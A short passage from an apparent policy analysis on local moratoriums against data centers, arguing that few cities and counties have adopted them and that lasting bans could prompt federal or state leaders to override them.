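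Shulman could reply that the local vetoes have survived because they have had so little effect. About 97% of the cities and counties that GatherGov follows had not adopted a moratorium by early September, so a developer could usually find another site, and a president who feared losing the race had little need to fight a particular county. If the pauses of 2026 become lasting bans and start to delay the data centers of 2028, leaders in Washington and the state capitals will have a much stronger reason to override them.
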